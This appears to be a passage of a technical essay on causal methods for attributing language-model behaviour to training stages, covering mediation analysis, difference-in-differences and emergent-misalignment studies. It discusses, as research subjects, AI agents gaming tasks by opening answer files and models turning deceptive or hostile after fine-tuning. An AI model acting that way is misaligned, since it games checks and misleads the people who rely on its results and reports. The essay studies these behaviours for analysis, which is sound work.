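On the 700 tasks whose status didn't change, the model takes exactly as many shortcuts as before. The rate on tasks it can't solve rose from 40% to 50% only because the training removed the 300 easier tasks from that group. The analyst has made an error called post-treatment selection, which means restricting the analysis to cases chosen by something the training changed. These counts don't support the estimate of +6.0 points, and the fall of 7.2 points may have come entirely through capability.

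A developer who still has both checkpoints can find this out by comparing them task by task. But one number is still missing, because nobody can observe how often the trained model would take shortcuts on the 300 middling tasks if it were still unable to solve them.

That number could be anything from 0 to 300, compared with 100 for the untrained model, so the natural direct effect could be anything from −10 to +20 points. If the developer assumes a rate between one third (the untrained model's rate on those tasks) and one half (the trained model's rate on the hardest ones), the range narrows to between 0 and +5 points. This is a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies an untestable assumption and reports how the answer changes.

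Imai and colleagues developed a method of this type for linear models because they thought sequential ignorability would often be too strong an assumption. An unmeasured confounder makes the errors in the equation for capability correlate with the errors in the equation for behaviour. The analyst tries a range of correlations and reports how strong the correlation would have to be to remove the indirect effect, but can't determine the true correlation from the data. Cinelli and colleagues list mediation among a dozen open challenges in causal inference, and say that assumptions of this kind are untestable and require knowledge of the subject. For language models, that means knowing why models become able to do some tasks and not others.

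### When training has a second consequence

Training rarely improves only one thing. Suppose reinforcement learning also makes the model better at following instructions. The model can then complete more tasks, because it no longer fails by misreading the request. It also more often obeys an instruction not to open the answer file, so it takes fewer shortcuts for a reason unrelated to difficulty. Instruction following is then a confounder of capability and behaviour that the training itself has changed.

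An analyst who ignores instruction following will credit its effect to capability. Adding it to a regression as an ordinary control doesn't help, because that removes part of what the training did. Zhou and Wodtke explain that when training changes such a confounder, even measuring it perfectly is not generally enough to identify the natural effects.

The problem is the term Y(1, C(0)), which combines the trained model's instruction following with a capability that came from the untrained model's instruction following. Separate test results for the two models show how often each follows instructions, but not whether they succeed on the same tasks.

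Suppose the untrained model follows instructions on 50% of tasks and the trained model on 80%. Training might have made the model start following instructions on 30% of tasks and stop on none, or start on 50% and stop on 20%. Suppose also that the untrained model can do a task exactly when it follows the instructions, and that the trained model takes a shortcut exactly when it ignores the instructions and the task is beyond its capability. The average of Y(1, C(0)) is then the share of tasks on which both models ignore the instructions. This share is 20% in the first case and 0% in the second, although each model's overall results are the same in both cases.

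Testing both checkpoints on the same tasks would show which case was true, if the models behave consistently across attempts. But the developer would still not know how the trained model behaves at a level of capability it no longer has.

Of the three approaches Zhou and Wodtke describe, one treats capability and instruction following as a joint mediator, so the direct effect is whatever passes through neither. Another puts them in causal order and measures the effect along each path. If instruction following comes first, the total effect divides into a direct part, a part through capability alone, and a part through instruction following, including the capability gains that result from better instruction following. These path-specific effects are useful if the order is right, but the order could easily be wrong, since a model that has learned more may also understand instructions better.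 Neither of these approaches gives the natural effect through capability alone when training also changes instruction following.

The remaining option is to estimate interventional effects. Let G(t) be a value of capability drawn at random from those that occur under training choice t, among tasks with the same characteristics before training. The interventional direct and indirect effects are

IDE = E[Y(1, G(0)) − Y(0, G(0))]

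IIE = E[Y(1, G(1)) − Y(1, G(0))].

The analyst now needs to know only how the untrained model's capability was distributed across similar tasks, not what it was on each one. The analyst also doesn't need to know how instruction following in one model relates to instruction following in the other. The confounders still have to be measured, but they can now include ones that the training changed. In the invented example, if the tasks were alike in every other way, the interventional effects would be +6.0 and −13.2, the same as one version of the natural effects.

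*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) describes an early form of this approach, in which the analyst chooses a distribution and draws the mediator's values from it. It also notes that a natural direct effect has an empirical meaning only if someone can say how to carry out the intervention that defines it. For capability, the intervention would be to make the trained model fail at particular tasks without changing its habits. Setting capability by a random draw requires much the same control over the model, so interventional effects still face this practical obstacle, though they avoid a statistical one.

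Interventional effects also measure something slightly different. They add up to what Zhou and Wodtke call the overall effect, which may not equal the total effect. The interventional indirect effect can also be non-zero when the change in capability did not affect shortcut-taking on any actual task. Suppose the training brings only database tasks within the model's reach, while being within reach affects shortcut-taking only on web-design tasks. The change in capability then neither causes nor prevents any shortcuts. But an analyst who did not record the type of task would assign some of the gains to web-design tasks in the random draw, and would report an indirect effect.

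### A version for models that nobody randomised

Outsiders who compare released models have a further problem, because the developers chose which models to train. Difference-in-differences, a common method for such cases, compares the change in a treated group with the change over the same period in an untreated group, so any fixed difference between the groups cancels out.

Deng, Wei and Ouyang (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Mediator*, extended the method to direct and indirect effects in the treated group. Their main assumption is that, among units that would have had the same value of the mediator without treatment, the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups if nobody had received the treatment. This would allow one company's language models to have always been more inclined to cheat than another's, as long as the gap would have stayed the same without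 treatment.

They applied the method to Job Corps, an American job-training programme. Training had a positive direct effect on short-term earnings at a given amount of work, but this was hidden in the total effect because people in training worked less. The invented shortcut example is similar. This method measures the direct effect with the mediator held at the level it reaches under treatment, so the direct effect in the example would be +3.6 points, not +6.0.

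Deng and colleagues acknowledge that trends from before the treatment cannot fully test the new assumption, because nobody can observe what capability a treated model would have had without the treatment. The method also requires that no unmeasured variable influence both the choice of treatment and the resulting capability. This condition would fail if developers selected promising models for reinforcement learning and the analyst lacked a good measure of earlier capability.

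The method also assumes that the treatment changes no confounder of the mediator and the outcome, even one the analyst can measure. Better instruction following would therefore cause the same problem as before. Deng and colleagues suggest using interventional effects when this is a concern. The untreated group must also include models as capable as the treated ones, which would be difficult at the frontier if nearly every strong model has had some reinforcement learning.

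When researchers can't defend these assumptions, they can still report how an estimate changes after adjustment without calling the result a direct effect. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) does this for an experiment that edited models' weights. It adds two measures of attention (how a model draws on earlier words) to a regression and reports how much the estimated effect of the edit shrinks. Because neither measure was randomised, the paper calls the result descriptive and doesn't report what percentage of the effect passed through each one.

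### Matched controls in research on emergent misalignment

The distinction between a loss of ability and a change of disposition matters for emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow data. In the original demonstration, GPT-4o learned to write insecure code and then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. If the fine-tuning also damages a model's knowledge, some of its bad answers may be ordinary mistakes.

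Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark called EMERGE to separate these. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets (104 combinations) and tested the resulting models on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours: hallucination, sycophancy, deception, discrimination, dangerous content, abusive content, hostility to humans, and help with weapons of mass destruction. Two other language models graded the answers. For each dataset, they left out test items on the same subject as the training data, so that bad medical advice from a model trained on such advice, for example, would not count as a broad effect.

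They score each behaviour separately because a single misalignment rate doesn't show which behaviours changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions that most earlier studies used, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Analysing capability requires separate scores because lost knowledge should affect hallucination more than abuse.

For a behaviour with rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, the score is

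Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

This score divides the increase by the largest possible increase. A score of 0 means no change, 1 means the worst possible rate, and a negative score means an improvement. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B.

Twelve of the thirteen datasets have a matched control with the same prompts but harmless answers. The exception is insecure code, whose control shares fewer than 5% of its prompts. The controls had an average score of −0.023, compared with 0.233 for the misaligned versions, so training on the same prompts did not produce the behaviour by itself. (The paper says in two places that the paired runs used the same random seed and in a third that the seeds differed, so chance differences between runs may account for a little of the gap.)

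Domingues and colleagues measured capability with three benchmarks that don't need a grader: ARC-Challenge for knowledge, GSM8K for mathematics and IFEval for following instructions. They flag a result as possibly confounded if the average falls by more than five percentage points while misalignment rises. Two models crossed this threshold when results were averaged over datasets. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points and had the highest misalignment score, so the researchers warn that part of that score may reflect lost capability. Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 points but had a misalignment score of only 0.217.

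A flag of this kind is a useful warning, but it does not adjust for lost capability or show how much of Ministral's 0.565 came from it. It also treats a loss of 4.9 points very differently from one of 5.1, and it depends on which benchmarks count. Fine-tuning on wrong mathematics lowered GSM8K scores by 22.6 points on average, but the researchers excluded that result from the capability average because the training data covered the same subject. The exclusion was reasonable, since the model may only have learned to give wrong answers, but it left the recorded change in capability for that dataset close to zero.

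### What the correlations can and cannot show

Domingues and colleagues also checked how the change in capability related to four behaviours that the graders scored against a reference answer. Lost knowledge is a particular concern for these behaviours, because a model that has forgotten the right answer may look dishonest.

| Behaviour | Correlation with change in capability | Average shift, misaligned data | Average shift, matched control |
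|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | −0.27 | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Sycophancy | −0.07 | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Deception | −0.16 | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Discrimination | −0.04 | 0.236 | −0.007 |

The correlations have the signs expected if losing capability increased misalignment, but they are weak. Domingues and colleagues conclude that capability loss explains only a small part of the variation in the shifts. This is a reasonable conclusion about the variation between fine-tuned models, but it does not estimate how much of the average shift occurred through capability.

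Capability loss could cause misalignment without explaining the differences in misalignment between models. If every dataset lowered every model's capability by five points, and this loss produced all the misalignment, capability would not vary between the fine-tuned models. It therefore could not explain why some became more misaligned than others, even though the whole effect passed through it. In the real data, five of the eight models gained or lost less than 1.5 points on average, so there is little variation in capability from which to detect a correlation. Noise in the capability scores would weaken the correlation further.

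Capability and misalignment can be correlated without one causing the other. For example, a dataset with more extreme answers might damage knowledge and separately teach a harmful persona. The 104 results also mix different base models, which may differ both in how easily they forget and in how easily they become misaligned.

The matched controls hold the prompts and the training procedure fixed, so the difference between a misaligned version and its control estimates the total effect of the answers in the training data. If harmful answers damage capability and harmless ones don't, the difference includes the effect of that damage. The average difference for the four behaviours in the table is about 0.28, and the design does not separate the direct part from the part through capability.

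Domingues and colleagues therefore combine the two checks. The misaligned versions lost 1.36 points of capability on average, while the controls gained 0.14. Domingues and colleagues argue that this gap of 1.5 points is too small to produce a difference of 0.28 in the score. The combined argument is more convincing than either check alone. For the gap to produce that difference, each lost point would have to add about 0.19 to the score. At that rate, Gemma-3-4B's loss of 5.9 points would have pushed its score above the maximum of 1, but its average over all eight behaviours was 0.217. The calculation is rough, since it assumes that each lost point adds the same amount to the score in every model. But it makes it unlikely that a general loss of ability, as these three benchmarks measure it, accounts for most of the effect.

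The argument is weaker for specific knowledge, because a model could keep its scores in school science and mathematics and still lose the facts behind the hallucination questions. An analyst could test for this by giving both versions a neutral quiz on those facts, then comparing their behaviour on the items where their knowledge agreed. This would give a direct effect for those items but, as with the 300 middling tasks in the invented example, it would leave out the items on which training had changed what the model knew.

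The benchmark also scores only coherent answers, which is another form of post-treatment selection. The share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and by 23 for Ministral. Domingues and colleagues recalculated the shifts using only items scored both before and after fine-tuning, and the new values correlated perfectly with the old ones, so a mismatch in items is unlikely to have produced the pattern of results. However, both calculations leave out the items on which the fine-tuned model had become incoherent, where lost capability may have mattered most.

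### Varying the dose

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) ran a different check, varying how wrong the training answers were. They collected wrong answers to questions on mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports rules, had a model rewrite them to be even more wrong, and sorted them into five levels. In mathematics, the levels range from careless slips to nonsense. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately.

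The model gave misaligned replies to 4% of unrelated questions after training on the mildest mathematics answers, and to over 60% after training on the most extreme ones. General capability stayed roughly the same. Some of the trivia data lowered MMLU scores and some of the cooking data lowered IFEval scores, but unlike misalignment, these losses did not grow as the answers became more wrong.

This is better evidence against a capability explanation than a correlation across thirteen unrelated datasets, because the subject and format stay the same within each domain. If lost capability caused the misalignment, the most misaligned models should also have lost the most capability. The comparison still doesn't quantify the direct effect, and it covers only the abilities the two benchmarks measure.

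In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model to answer as though a single fact were different, for instance as though the United Kingdom had voted to stay in the European Union. They did this for twelve facts but report capability checks for only two, Brexit and Germany's legalization of cannabis. MMLU scores stayed within about one point of the original model's. IFEval scores fell five to eight points below those of a control trained on the true version of the same fact, and the control had itself lost some ability to follow instructions.

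Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this loss modest. EMERGE's flag might have missed it because it averages over benchmarks, so a loss of eight points on one test and none on another would average only four. The results are good evidence that lost general knowledge did not cause the misalignment on these two facts. They are weaker evidence against a role for instruction following, which the training changed and which could affect how a model answers almost any question.

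The researchers' own explanation also involves a mediator, but the mediator is belief rather than capability. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate how strongly each model still represented the true fact after learning to state the false one. Across the twelve facts, models that still represented the true fact more strongly were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions. When the training data instead described a coherent world in which the false fact was true, the models believed it more and became less misaligned on eleven of the twelve facts.

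Changing the framing is a real experiment, but at best it randomises the training data. The researchers measured belief afterwards, just as other studies measure capability. Even at the same measured level of belief, misalignment rose more slowly under the coherent-world framing. Either the framing also affects misalignment by some route other than belief, or the probe measures belief imperfectly.

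## The view that stage effects require changing the training itself

Measuring the total effect of a training stage requires comparing a model with the same model trained without that stage. Nobody has trained this second model yet, but researchers who favour experiments think developers should. If the two models are trained identically except for that stage, only the stage and chance can explain the difference between them, whereas adjusting for test tasks or capability always rests on an assumption about why two models differ. Splitting the effect into direct and indirect parts would still involve a model that nobody can train.

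Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers also use cheaper substitutes. They compare released models, rerun only the last part of training, experiment on small models with artificial data, or use the original run's records to estimate what a rerun would have produced.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

Developers often release a base model together with its post-trained version, and the difference between the two is the effect of post-training as a whole. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to test how well language models predict what people do in psychology experiments.

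Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts from about 208,000 participants, with nearly 26 million responses. Each transcript includes the instructions, what the participant saw and how they responded, for example when asked whether "bunkpunk" is an English word. The model reads the transcript and assigns a probability to each response the participant made. Its score is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so a lower score means better predictions.

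Binz and colleagues compared post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their own base models. For each experiment they calculated Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, and then averaged it over experiments. Post-trained models predicted human behaviour less well, by a d of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that also process images. These effects are small, since even 0.2 is conventionally considered small, but they were in the same direction in almost every pair. Each pair shares a base model, so differences between base models cannot explain the effects.

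Post-training might simply make models more certain. Suppose 70% of people choose option A and 30% choose B. A base model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an average log loss of 0.61. A post-trained model that gives A a probability of 0.95 has a worse loss, 0.93, because it gives only 0.05 to the option that 30% of people choose. Both models still favour A, which matches the choice of 70% of people.

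To test this explanation, Binz and colleagues counted how often each model's preferred option matched the person's choice in experiments with a fixed set of options. If only certainty had changed, post-trained models should have matched people at least as often as base models. The post-trained models matched people less often in every family, so post-training must also have changed which answers the models prefer. The test does not show how much of the worse score comes from certainty. A researcher could estimate that by making each model's probabilities more or less extreme until they best fit the human data, then measuring the remaining gap.

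The test format is another possible cause. Post-trained models are trained with a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's message from the reply, and the main comparison left it out. But instruction-tuned models did even worse with the template, so its absence does not explain the gap. Some of the gap may come from the task itself, because in either format the model has to continue a written record of someone else's choices, which resembles a base model's training more than an assistant's work.

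A comparison of this kind also cannot separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training or reinforcement learning, and it leaves out similar training that came earlier, such as the instructions in Olmo 3's midtraining data. The content of the training matters too. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of psychology experiments, and it predicted people better on tasks outside its training set, with an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). Further training evidently doesn't have to make a model less human-like, and the negative results describe the recipes that developers currently use.

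### Swapping recipes between base models

Among instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap grew from an average d of 0.02 for Qwen2 and 0.04 for Qwen2.5 to 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. Binz and colleagues take this as a sign that newer post-training moves models further from human behaviour. That may be right, but the base models also predicted people better with each generation, so the newer ones may have had more accuracy to lose.

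An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving each base model the other generation's post-training.

| | Qwen2's post-training | Qwen3.5's post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 base | 0.02 | unknown |
| Qwen3.5 base | unknown | 0.16 |

If the post-training recipe causes the larger gap, the old base model should show a gap near 0.16 after the new recipe, and the new base model should show a gap near 0.02 after the old recipe. If the base model causes it, the two values should be swapped. Both values could also be near 0.02, which would mean that the larger gap needs the new recipe and the new base model together.

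The developer could run this experiment, but outsiders usually lack the post-training data. Swapping small public datasets is easier, and Domingues and colleagues did this on a large scale in their study of emergent misalignment. They trained all eight models on the same thirteen datasets, so the data cannot account for the wide differences between the models' average scores.

With a swap of this kind, researchers can attribute the difference only to the starting model as a whole. Those eight models differed in size, design, pretraining data and earlier post-training, and any of these could have made a model easier to misalign. To isolate the effect of pretraining data, researchers would need base models that differ in nothing else, and would have to pay to pretrain them. The training recipe may also suit one model better than another. A learning rate that works well for one base model can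 be too high for another, and the resulting damage would look like a difference in susceptibility.

### Changing the dose

Removing a dataset can show whether it had an effect. Varying the amount of that data can also show how the effect grows, and sometimes why a behaviour appeared when it did.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, describe a behaviour that calls for such an experiment. They tested checkpoints of Pythia, a family of small open models, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. After 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter version preferred the right name in only 32% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing. By the end of training it was nearly always right. Its general ability to predict text improved throughout the period when it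 was getting these sentences wrong.

Dahiya and Blondin compared the internals of checkpoints and traced the dip to components that copy the repeated name. These components develop earlier than the ones that suppress the name. They could not establish why copying comes first. Suppression may become useful only once the model has started copying, or the model may happen to learn copying sooner from its training data. They say that deciding between these explanations would require changing the data or intervening during training.

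The dip also appeared in nine more runs, each with a different random seed, data order or set of initial weights, so one unlucky ordering of the data is not the cause. But reordering the data doesn't change how much there is of each kind. Researchers could test the effect of the mix by training copies of the model with half, the same and twice the usual number of sentences in which one name repeats and the other is the right answer. If the mix determines whether copying or suppression develops first, enough of these sentences might make suppression develop first. If suppression depends on copying, it should develop after copying however many of these sentences there are.

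An easier approach is to use doses that already vary, for instance by checking whether models do better on topics that appear more often in their training data. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, show how this can go wrong. They used artificial languages, in which they could set the dose exactly and calculate the right answer.

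Each language came from a probabilistic finite automaton, a machine that moves at random between a fixed set of states and produces a symbol at each move. One automaton produced either strings of only a's or strings with an odd number of b's, and a single setting controlled how often it produced each kind. Lowering that setting leaves fewer odd-b strings to learn from, but it also changes the average string length. If a model then does badly on odd-b strings, it may have been trained on too few of them, the change in length may have affected its training, or the rule may be hard for that type of model.

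The usual procedure is to generate many training sets, group them by how often the target appears, and compare the resulting models. Let a be the automaton, n the number of times the target appears and M the trained model's error on it. The average error in a group is

Σ E[M | a, n] P(a | n),

where the sum runs over automata. Automata that naturally produce the target n times get the most weight. If the researcher instead makes every automaton produce the target n times, the average is

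Σ E[M | a, n] P(a),

and each automaton keeps its ordinary weight.

Suppose half the automata are easy to learn and half are hard. The easy ones rarely produce the target, so they account for 90% of the training sets with 100 occurrences but only 10% of those with 1,000. The averages would then be as follows.

| Occurrences | Error, easy automata | Error, hard automata | Average after grouping | Average after intervening |
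|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.175 |

More data reduces the error for both kinds of automaton, but the average error after grouping nearly doubles. A researcher who relied on that average would conclude that more data makes the model worse.

A researcher could carry out the intervention by generating training sets at random until one had the right count, but for unusual counts this would take far too long. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues instead keep track of counts inside the automaton. They replace each probability with a list with one entry for each possible number of target occurrences, and they define multiplication so that joining two pieces of a string adds their counts. This gives the probability of every count from every state. The program then sets how many occurrences each string will contain, so that the total is exactly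 n, and generates the strings one symbol at a time, choosing each symbol according to how many occurrences remain.

In their broadest experiment, they generated 952 random automata with 50 states each and intervened on 97 of them. They trained one transformer (the design behind today's language models) and one LSTM (an older design) on each training set. The error on a target symbol fell as they intervened to make the symbol more frequent. When they only grouped the training sets by how often the symbol occurred, the error rose to a peak at around 250 occurrences, then fell. The automata that naturally produced few occurrences were easier to learn, as in the invented example.

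The discrepancy also appeared when one automaton's structure stayed fixed and only its probabilities varied. When the target was rare, the two methods' errors differed by a factor of about ten at some states. The problem therefore doesn't depend on mixing very different languages.

Intervening to put more b's in a set of 500 strings usually makes the strings longer too. The estimate therefore includes the effects of whatever else changes with the count in that language. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues also point out that natural language would require approximate labels, because nobody can count exactly how often a training corpus exercises a skill. Their models were all one size, so the results are weak evidence of how much data a large language model needs. But they do show that it is risky to infer the effect of a dataset from its natural frequency, especially since the confounding in real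 text is probably worse.

### Using the order of the training data

The original training run can sometimes serve as something close to an experiment. Developers usually shuffle their pretraining data, so a model sees documents in random order. At any checkpoint, researchers can compare the documents the model has just seen with those it has yet to see, which lets them study memorisation without training a second model. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Pietro Lesci and colleagues that studied memorisation through potential outcomes.

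Difference-in-differences suits this situation. Let Y be the model's average prediction error on a group of documents, measured at one checkpoint before the model sees the first group and at another afterwards. The effect of seeing those documents is

(Y_seen,after − Y_seen,before) − (Y_unseen,after − Y_unseen,before).

Suppose the error falls from 3.00 to 2.70 on documents the model has seen, and from 3.02 to 2.90 on documents it has not yet seen. The 0.12 drop on the unseen documents comes from the model getting better at text in general. The remaining 0.18 of the 0.30 drop on the seen documents is the estimated effect of having seen them.

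The method assumes that, without the exposure, the error would have fallen equally in both groups. Economists who apply it to companies or regions often struggle to defend this assumption. Shuffling makes it much easier to defend here, since on average the two groups differ only in when the model saw them. The later documents only have to be unseen at the second checkpoint, but the comparison group shrinks as training goes on, so a researcher who wants to follow an effect to the end needs documents that the developer kept out of training completely.

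Using the training order takes much less compute than training separate copies with and without a passage, as Speck and Shepard did, because a single run provides thousands of documents. It also works on a model whose developer has saved checkpoints and recorded the order of the data but will never train it again.

However, the method measures a narrower effect. If training on a chemistry document improves the model's predictions for all chemistry texts, the subtraction removes that shared gain, because the unseen chemistry texts improve too. Only the model's advantage on the document itself remains, which is a reasonable measure of memorisation but a poor measure of what the model learned from the document.

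This design is also difficult to extend to whole stages. Whether a document comes at step 1,000 or step 5,000 is random, but developers deliberately put supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. Everything the model does at the later checkpoint comes after fine-tuning, so there is no group of unaffected behaviours for comparison. A researcher could use behaviours that fine-tuning should not affect, but choosing them requires already knowing much of the answer.

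### Estimating a skipped stage without a rerun

Zhang and colleagues try to calculate what a rerun without the stage would have produced. Their method, the Accountability Attribution Score, removes the stage's updates mathematically and calculates how that would have changed the rest of training.

They assume a common training procedure in which each step changes the weights θ and a velocity v, which carries over part of the earlier updates. With G as the average gradient of the training loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), η as the learning rate, μ as the momentum and λ as the weight decay, step k is

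v_{k+1} = μv_k + G_k + λθ_k

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η_k v_{k+1}.

In the hypothetical rerun, the weights and velocity stay frozen during the skipped stage, and every later step uses the same data batch and learning rate as in the real run.

The calculation starts with a single step, t, which changed the weights by −η_t v_{t+1} and the velocity by v_{t+1} − v_t. These are the initial differences between the real run and a run that skips the step.

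The differences then pass through the remaining steps. If the weights are slightly different, the gradient at the next step is slightly different as well, and the matrix H of second derivatives of the loss gives the size of that change to a first approximation. Writing Δ for the difference between the two runs,

Δv_{k+1} = (H_k + λI)Δθ_k + μΔv_k

Δθ_{k+1} = Δθ_k − η_k Δv_{k+1},

where I is the identity matrix. Repeating this until the last step gives E_t, the estimated difference in the final weights.

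The curvature of the loss determines whether the difference shrinks or grows. For a single weight trained without momentum or weight decay, each later step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the second derivative of the loss. If η = 0.1 and h = 2, an initial difference of 0.5 shrinks to 0.26 after three steps. If h = −2 instead, it grows to 0.86.

To convert the difference in weights into a difference in behaviour, Zhang and colleagues take the gradient of the final model's performance on a test item x and form the dot product

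τ_t ≈ ∇γ(x, θ_K) · E_t.

Here θ_K is the final set of weights and γ is a measure of performance, which in their experiments is the log-likelihood of a given label. The dot product multiplies each weight's estimated change by the item's sensitivity to that weight and adds up the results. Because E_t doesn't depend on the test item, a researcher can calculate it once and reuse it for any number of questions about the model.

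The estimated effect of the whole stage is the sum of τ_t over its steps, with each step's contribution estimated as though the rest of the stage had gone ahead. The sum also includes the effect of the training settings, so "stage" here means the data and settings together. When Zhang and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth partway through a small run, the estimated effects of the later steps also shrank.

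### Comparing the estimates with real reruns

Zhang and colleagues checked the method by retraining small models with a stage skipped. For each stage, they calculated the correlation between the estimated and real effects across test items. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the correlation averaged 0.946 over five stages. These were a single inserted image, a set of mislabelled images, and three periods of training on digits rotated by different angles.

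They repeated the check with three-stage training on photographs of faces (CelebA), online comments (CivilComments) and chest X-rays.

| Data | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

These correlations are mostly high, so the method seems good at finding which test items a stage helped or harmed most. But a correlation doesn't change if every estimate is ten times too small, or if all the estimates are too high by the same amount, so it is not evidence of how large the effect was, or even of whether the stage helped on average.

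Adding up the effects of single steps can cause this kind of error. Suppose a model has one weight that starts at 1, and each training step moves it 20% of the remaining distance to its best value, 0. After a stage of 20 steps, the weight is 0.012. Skipping the whole stage would leave it at 1, a difference of 0.988. Skipping only one step would leave it at 0.014, a difference of about 0.003, because the other 19 steps still move it nearly all the way to 0. Adding up 20 of these differences gives 0.058, about a seventeenth of the true effect.

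If the model's performance on each test item changes in proportion to the weight, the estimates have a correlation of 1 with a real rerun, even though every estimate is too small by the same factor. That error would matter a great deal to someone deciding which of two stages caused a change, because a long stage in which many steps teach the same thing could get a lower score than a short stage with a much smaller effect.

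Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues provides some evidence about whether the method correctly estimates the direction of a stage's effect. They trained a classifier to recognise blonde hair in CelebA, where hair colour is associated with gender, and divided the training into ten stages. Using gender as the label, they estimated how much each stage had raised the log-likelihood the model gave to the person's gender. When they retrained without the two stages with the highest estimates, this log-likelihood fell by 0.113. When they left out the stage with the lowest estimate, it rose by 0.086. Shorter training alone would probably not cause changes in opposite directions, so the method had at least ranked the extreme stages usefully. They found the same pattern for a religious term in the online comments.

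### The error bound and the size of the models

Zhang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the error in the estimated final state of the model:

error ≤ (L D² / 2Λ) e^{2ηΛ(K − t₁)}.

D is the total size of the updates the skipped stage would have made, L is how quickly the curvature of the loss can change, and Λ is how strongly training can amplify a small difference. K − t₁ is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training, and η is the highest learning rate.

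The limit on the error grows exponentially with the amount of training that remains. If η is 0.001 and Λ is 1, the exponential factor is about 7 with 1,000 steps left and about 485 million with 10,000 steps left. This is a worst case, so the actual error may be far smaller, but the formula gives no useful guarantee for an early stage. This matters because skipping an early stage in a real rerun takes the most compute, which is when a developer would most like a dependable estimate.

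The CelebA results fit this pattern, with the lowest correlation for the earliest stage. In the X-ray results, however, the last stage had the lowest correlation, so the amount of remaining training is not the only thing that matters.

The formula also misses the error in the one-weight example. The curvature there is constant, so L is 0 and the formula gives a maximum error of 0, but the estimate is wrong by a factor of 17. This happens because the estimator carries each removed update through the later steps of the same stage, which are absent from the hypothetical rerun, and the derivation for a whole stage does not account for this. A single-step stage does not have this problem, and the reasoning behind the formula is sounder there.

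All of these tests used small training runs. The MNIST models had two or three layers, and the run with rotated digits used 2,000 images. For the test on comments, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma 3 language model on 5,000 examples, but only to label comments as toxic or not. They describe applying the method to large-scale pretraining as an open question.

One obstacle is the amount of computation, since for a model with 7 billion weights, the full matrix that carries differences from one step to the next would have about 2 × 10²⁰ entries. Zhang and colleagues approximate the second derivatives from gradients, and suggest treating each layer separately or using only the last layer. Each shortcut adds an error that the formula does not account for. The method also needs an accurate record of the training, and its equations describe a simpler procedure than the Adam family of optimisers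 normally used for language models.

Applying the method to behaviour such as cheating would also take extra work. The method needs a measure of performance that changes smoothly with the weights, such as the probability of a particular answer. Whether an agent opens a file of answers after forty steps of work does not change smoothly. A researcher could instead use the probability of a recorded cheating attempt, but this would give the stage's effect on that attempt, not on how often the model cheats.

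### What it means to skip a stage

Even a developer who can afford a real rerun has to decide how to run the stages after the skipped one, because later stages usually depend on earlier ones. For example, developers choose the learning rate, data and length of reinforcement learning to suit a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, the model may seldom produce an answer that the automatic check can read, so it receives few rewards and learns little. The rerun would then show a large effect of fine-tuning, but much of that effect would come from reinforcement learning that no longer suited the model.

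Critics can reasonably object that no developer would build a model that way. A developer who skipped fine-tuning would adjust the later stages. Suppose the finished model takes shortcuts on 12% of tasks. Without fine-tuning, it would take them on 30% if reinforcement learning stayed the same, and on 18% if the developer adjusted reinforcement learning to the new starting point. Fine-tuning lowers the rate by 18 percentage points in the first comparison and by 6 in the second.

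Both numbers are correct, but they measure different effects. The −18 points are what fine-tuning contributed to this particular model, given the training that followed. Zhang and colleagues define this effect, and it suits an investigation into why a released model behaves as it does. The −6 points are what the developer would lose by leaving fine-tuning out of the next model, which is more useful for planning. The 12-point difference is a form of interaction between the stages, and a report that gives only one number should state what happened to the later training.

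Keeping the later training the same is ambiguous in reinforcement learning, because the model's own attempts are its training data. A rerun can replay the original attempts, so that the model learns from answers it might never have given, or generate new ones, which changes the data even though the procedure is the same. The estimator of Zhang and colleagues keeps every later batch fixed, which corresponds to replaying the original attempts. Most developers would probably consider new attempts the more natural choice for reinforcement learning, but the estimator cannot supply them.

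A developer who adjusts the later stages has to put equal effort into both versions. If the developer compares a carefully tuned model such as Olmo 3 with a variant that had a single attempt, some of the stage's apparent benefit comes from the tuning. A fair comparison would set the number of attempts in advance and use the same selection rule for both versions.

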